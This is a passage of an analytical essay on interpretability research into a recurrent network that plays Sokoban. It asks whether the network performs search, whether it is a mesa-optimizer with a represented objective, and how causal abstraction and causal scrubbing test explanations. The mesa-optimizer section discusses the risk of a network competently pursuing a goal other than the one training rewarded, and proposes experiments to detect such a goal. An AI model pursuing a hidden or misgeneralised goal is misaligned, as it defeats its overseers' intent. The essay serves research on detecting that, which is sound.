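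The blog post *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* describes a simpler case, from earlier work at the organisation behind both of Taufeeque and colleagues' papers. The network solves loop-free mazes by a form of dead-end filling. Positive and negative marks spread through the corridors, and a junction becomes negative only if all the marks reaching it are negative. The post calls this "technically a learned optimizer" because the procedure can connect any two goals, but adds that its range of goals is very limited. The Sokoban network does more, since it can hold two workable routes and drop one, but both networks spread positive and negative signals by local steps.

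The disagreement is substantive where the two descriptions predict different behaviour, and one difference is memory. A standard depth-first search keeps a record of the options it has not yet tried. In the dead-end level, the alternative route seems instead to form anew once the competing route weakens, and researchers have found no list of untried options. The agent that endlessly swapped two boxes on one target also behaved as if it had no record of having tried this before.

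The DRC is also incomplete. A systematic search with enough time and memory solves every solvable level of fixed size, but the DRC's solve rate stops rising after about six thinking steps. Guez and colleagues ran a hand-written tree search guided by a small DRC(1,1) on the hard levels. It solved 94% of them in ten hours, while a DRC(9,1) without the tree search solved 80% in under 48 minutes. The DRC could still be searching, since some search methods also discard alternatives to save time, but it does not keep working through possibilities for as long as it is run.

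The most important difference is whether the network evaluates the whole board as it would be after a sequence of pushes. Bush and colleagues' corridor levels come close to testing this, because the agent has to detect that an attractive push would block a later route. But the conflict appears at a single square, where one plan leaves a box and another needs to pass, so a local rule could detect it without computing the later board.

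A better experiment would use conflicts that can't be detected from any single square. If box A's route crosses box B's starting square, there is no problem as long as B can move first. But if B's route also crosses A's starting square, each box has to wait for the other, and one of them needs a detour. A matched control level would have the same number of crossings but could be solved without a detour by moving the boxes in the right order. For example, A's route could cross the starting squares of B and C. The researchers would make the routes equal in length, turns and arrival time, then check whether the network chooses the detour only when the boxes block each other. Levels with three boxes, each blocking the next in a loop, would guard against the network using a learned response to common pairs.

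If the network passed, it would have to represent the order of moves or something equivalent, and a rule that treats each crossing separately would not be enough. If it failed even with plenty of thinking time, "search for routes" would describe it better than "search for solutions to the level". Existing probes don't settle this. Taufeeque and colleagues could predict which target would receive the next box with an F1 of 54.3%, and they did somewhat better at predicting which box would move next. But editing these predictions changed the agent's choice in only about 5% of attempts, so they have not found where the network sets the order.

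### The mesa-optimizer claim

A network is a mesa-optimizer in Hubinger and colleagues' sense only if it searches and an objective represented inside it guides the search. Taufeeque and colleagues say their work settles whether mesa-optimizers exist among agents. They exclude an earlier candidate, transformers that fit a linear regression to the examples in their prompt, because fitting a regression is not agent behaviour.

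The claim has support, because training produced a process that holds possible routes, favours those that connect boxes to targets, and uses the result to act. This process also works on layouts the network has never seen. Whether it counts as search depends on the standard, as the table shows. The Sokoban network easily meets the broad standard that *A recurrent CNN finds maze paths by filling dead ends* uses, but so does a procedure that never compares two workable routes.

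The internal objective is harder to establish. Taufeeque and colleagues point out that the path activations leave out the step penalty, and treat this as a harmless difference between the network's learned values and its training reward. It could equally be a flaw in how the network pursues the right goal. Nobody would call moving boxes down one of the network's goals just because its weights break ties that way. A researcher can assign one quirk to the goal and another to the mechanism only if the goal and the mechanism can be separated inside the network.

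The agent that kept swapping two boxes shows how difficult this is, because two explanations predict the same endless swapping. Its internal objective might be to move one box to a target, applied to each box in turn, rather than to have every box on a target. Or it might have the correct objective but fail to coordinate the boxes.

Changing the objective inside the network would be more informative. A researcher could edit the activations that mark targets so that an ordinary floor square counts as one. If the network then planned complete routes to that square, avoided dead ends on the way and pushed a box there, it would have a represented objective that guides the rest of the process. If the edit produced only a few stray path marks, the goal would be spread through the weights and harder to call a represented objective. The second result is quite possible, because the encoder directly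 starts paths at targets in many channels.

The network is also a limited model of the danger that made mesa-optimizers a concern, which is that a network might competently pursue a goal other than the one training rewarded. In the published examples, it pursues the rewarded goal, but imperfectly. To study a wrong goal, researchers could train a copy on levels where every target is in the lower half of the board, then move the targets to the upper half. If paths began to grow from the usual target area instead of from the targets, the wrong goal would be visible before the agent moved. This would be a step towards reliably telling whether a network is an optimizer and what its true goal is, which Taufeeque and colleagues described as their aim in their talk.

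"Mesa-optimizer" is therefore a reasonable label for the network in a weak sense, because it has learned a general process that steers boxes towards targets. The evidence does not yet show that it has a separate objective for scoring whole plans.

### What an algorithmic explanation has to do

Arguments over the word "search" are easier to settle when the description of the mechanism is precise enough to test. It should predict what the network will do on inputs that weren't used to form it. The account of the Sokoban network's weights has done this in a few cases. Researchers used it to predict correctly that the network could be made to take a longer route and that stronger kernels would carry plans further on large boards.

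Taufeeque and colleagues argue that an explanation based on weights applies to all inputs, unlike explanations of language models that trace cause and effect within a single prompt. The weights do apply to all inputs, but a simplified account of them may fail on some, because it averages over many kernels and leaves out the old cell state.

An explanation should also hold when parts of the network's computation are replaced. In causal abstraction, a framework that Geiger and colleagues developed in 2021, the researcher writes the proposed algorithm as a small program and matches each of its variables to part of the network. Suppose one variable is the direction a box will leave its square, which is down in one position and right in another. The researcher copies the variable's value from the second position into the first, both in the program and in the network. If the program now sends the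 agent to the left side of the box, the network should do the same. The Sokoban interventions resemble this test but are more lenient, since the researchers chose the new values themselves and counted a success if any one of several directions worked.

Causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, tests what an explanation says does not matter. If a channel encodes only "a box will soon be pushed down from here", its activation should be interchangeable with that from any other level where the same is true. The researcher makes all the swaps that the explanation permits, and fills the supposedly irrelevant parts with activations from random inputs. A simple score is

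(scrubbed performance − floor) / (original performance − floor),

where the floor is the performance with the relevant information destroyed. The Sokoban network solves 76.6% of medium levels. If it still solved 46% after scrubbing, and the floor were zero, the explanation would preserve 60% of its performance.

A high score alone doesn't make an explanation good. An explanation in which every detail of every activation matters would permit no swaps and score 100% while explaining nothing, so the size of the description has to count against it. Taufeeque and colleagues compare explanations partly by the size of the algorithm they describe, and by that measure theirs goes further than most work on language models. But a large description can still be inaccurate, so size and accuracy need separate measurements.

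We also need to measure how much remains unexplained, and the regression that checked the channel labels gives a rough estimate. The labels explain about 44% of the variance in box-movement channels (a correlation of 66.4%) and about 26% in agent-movement channels. The researchers regard the correlations as lower bounds, because simple yes-or-no labels miss the gradual growth of a plan and the routes that the network evaluates and discards. Their automatic labelling method also agreed only partly with their own labels, with an F1 of 73.7% for box and agent channels.

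The unexplained part's function matters as much as its size. The present description cannot rule out that the network compares plans for the whole board, because it could do so in the 21 unlabelled channels or as part of the unexplained coordination between boxes.
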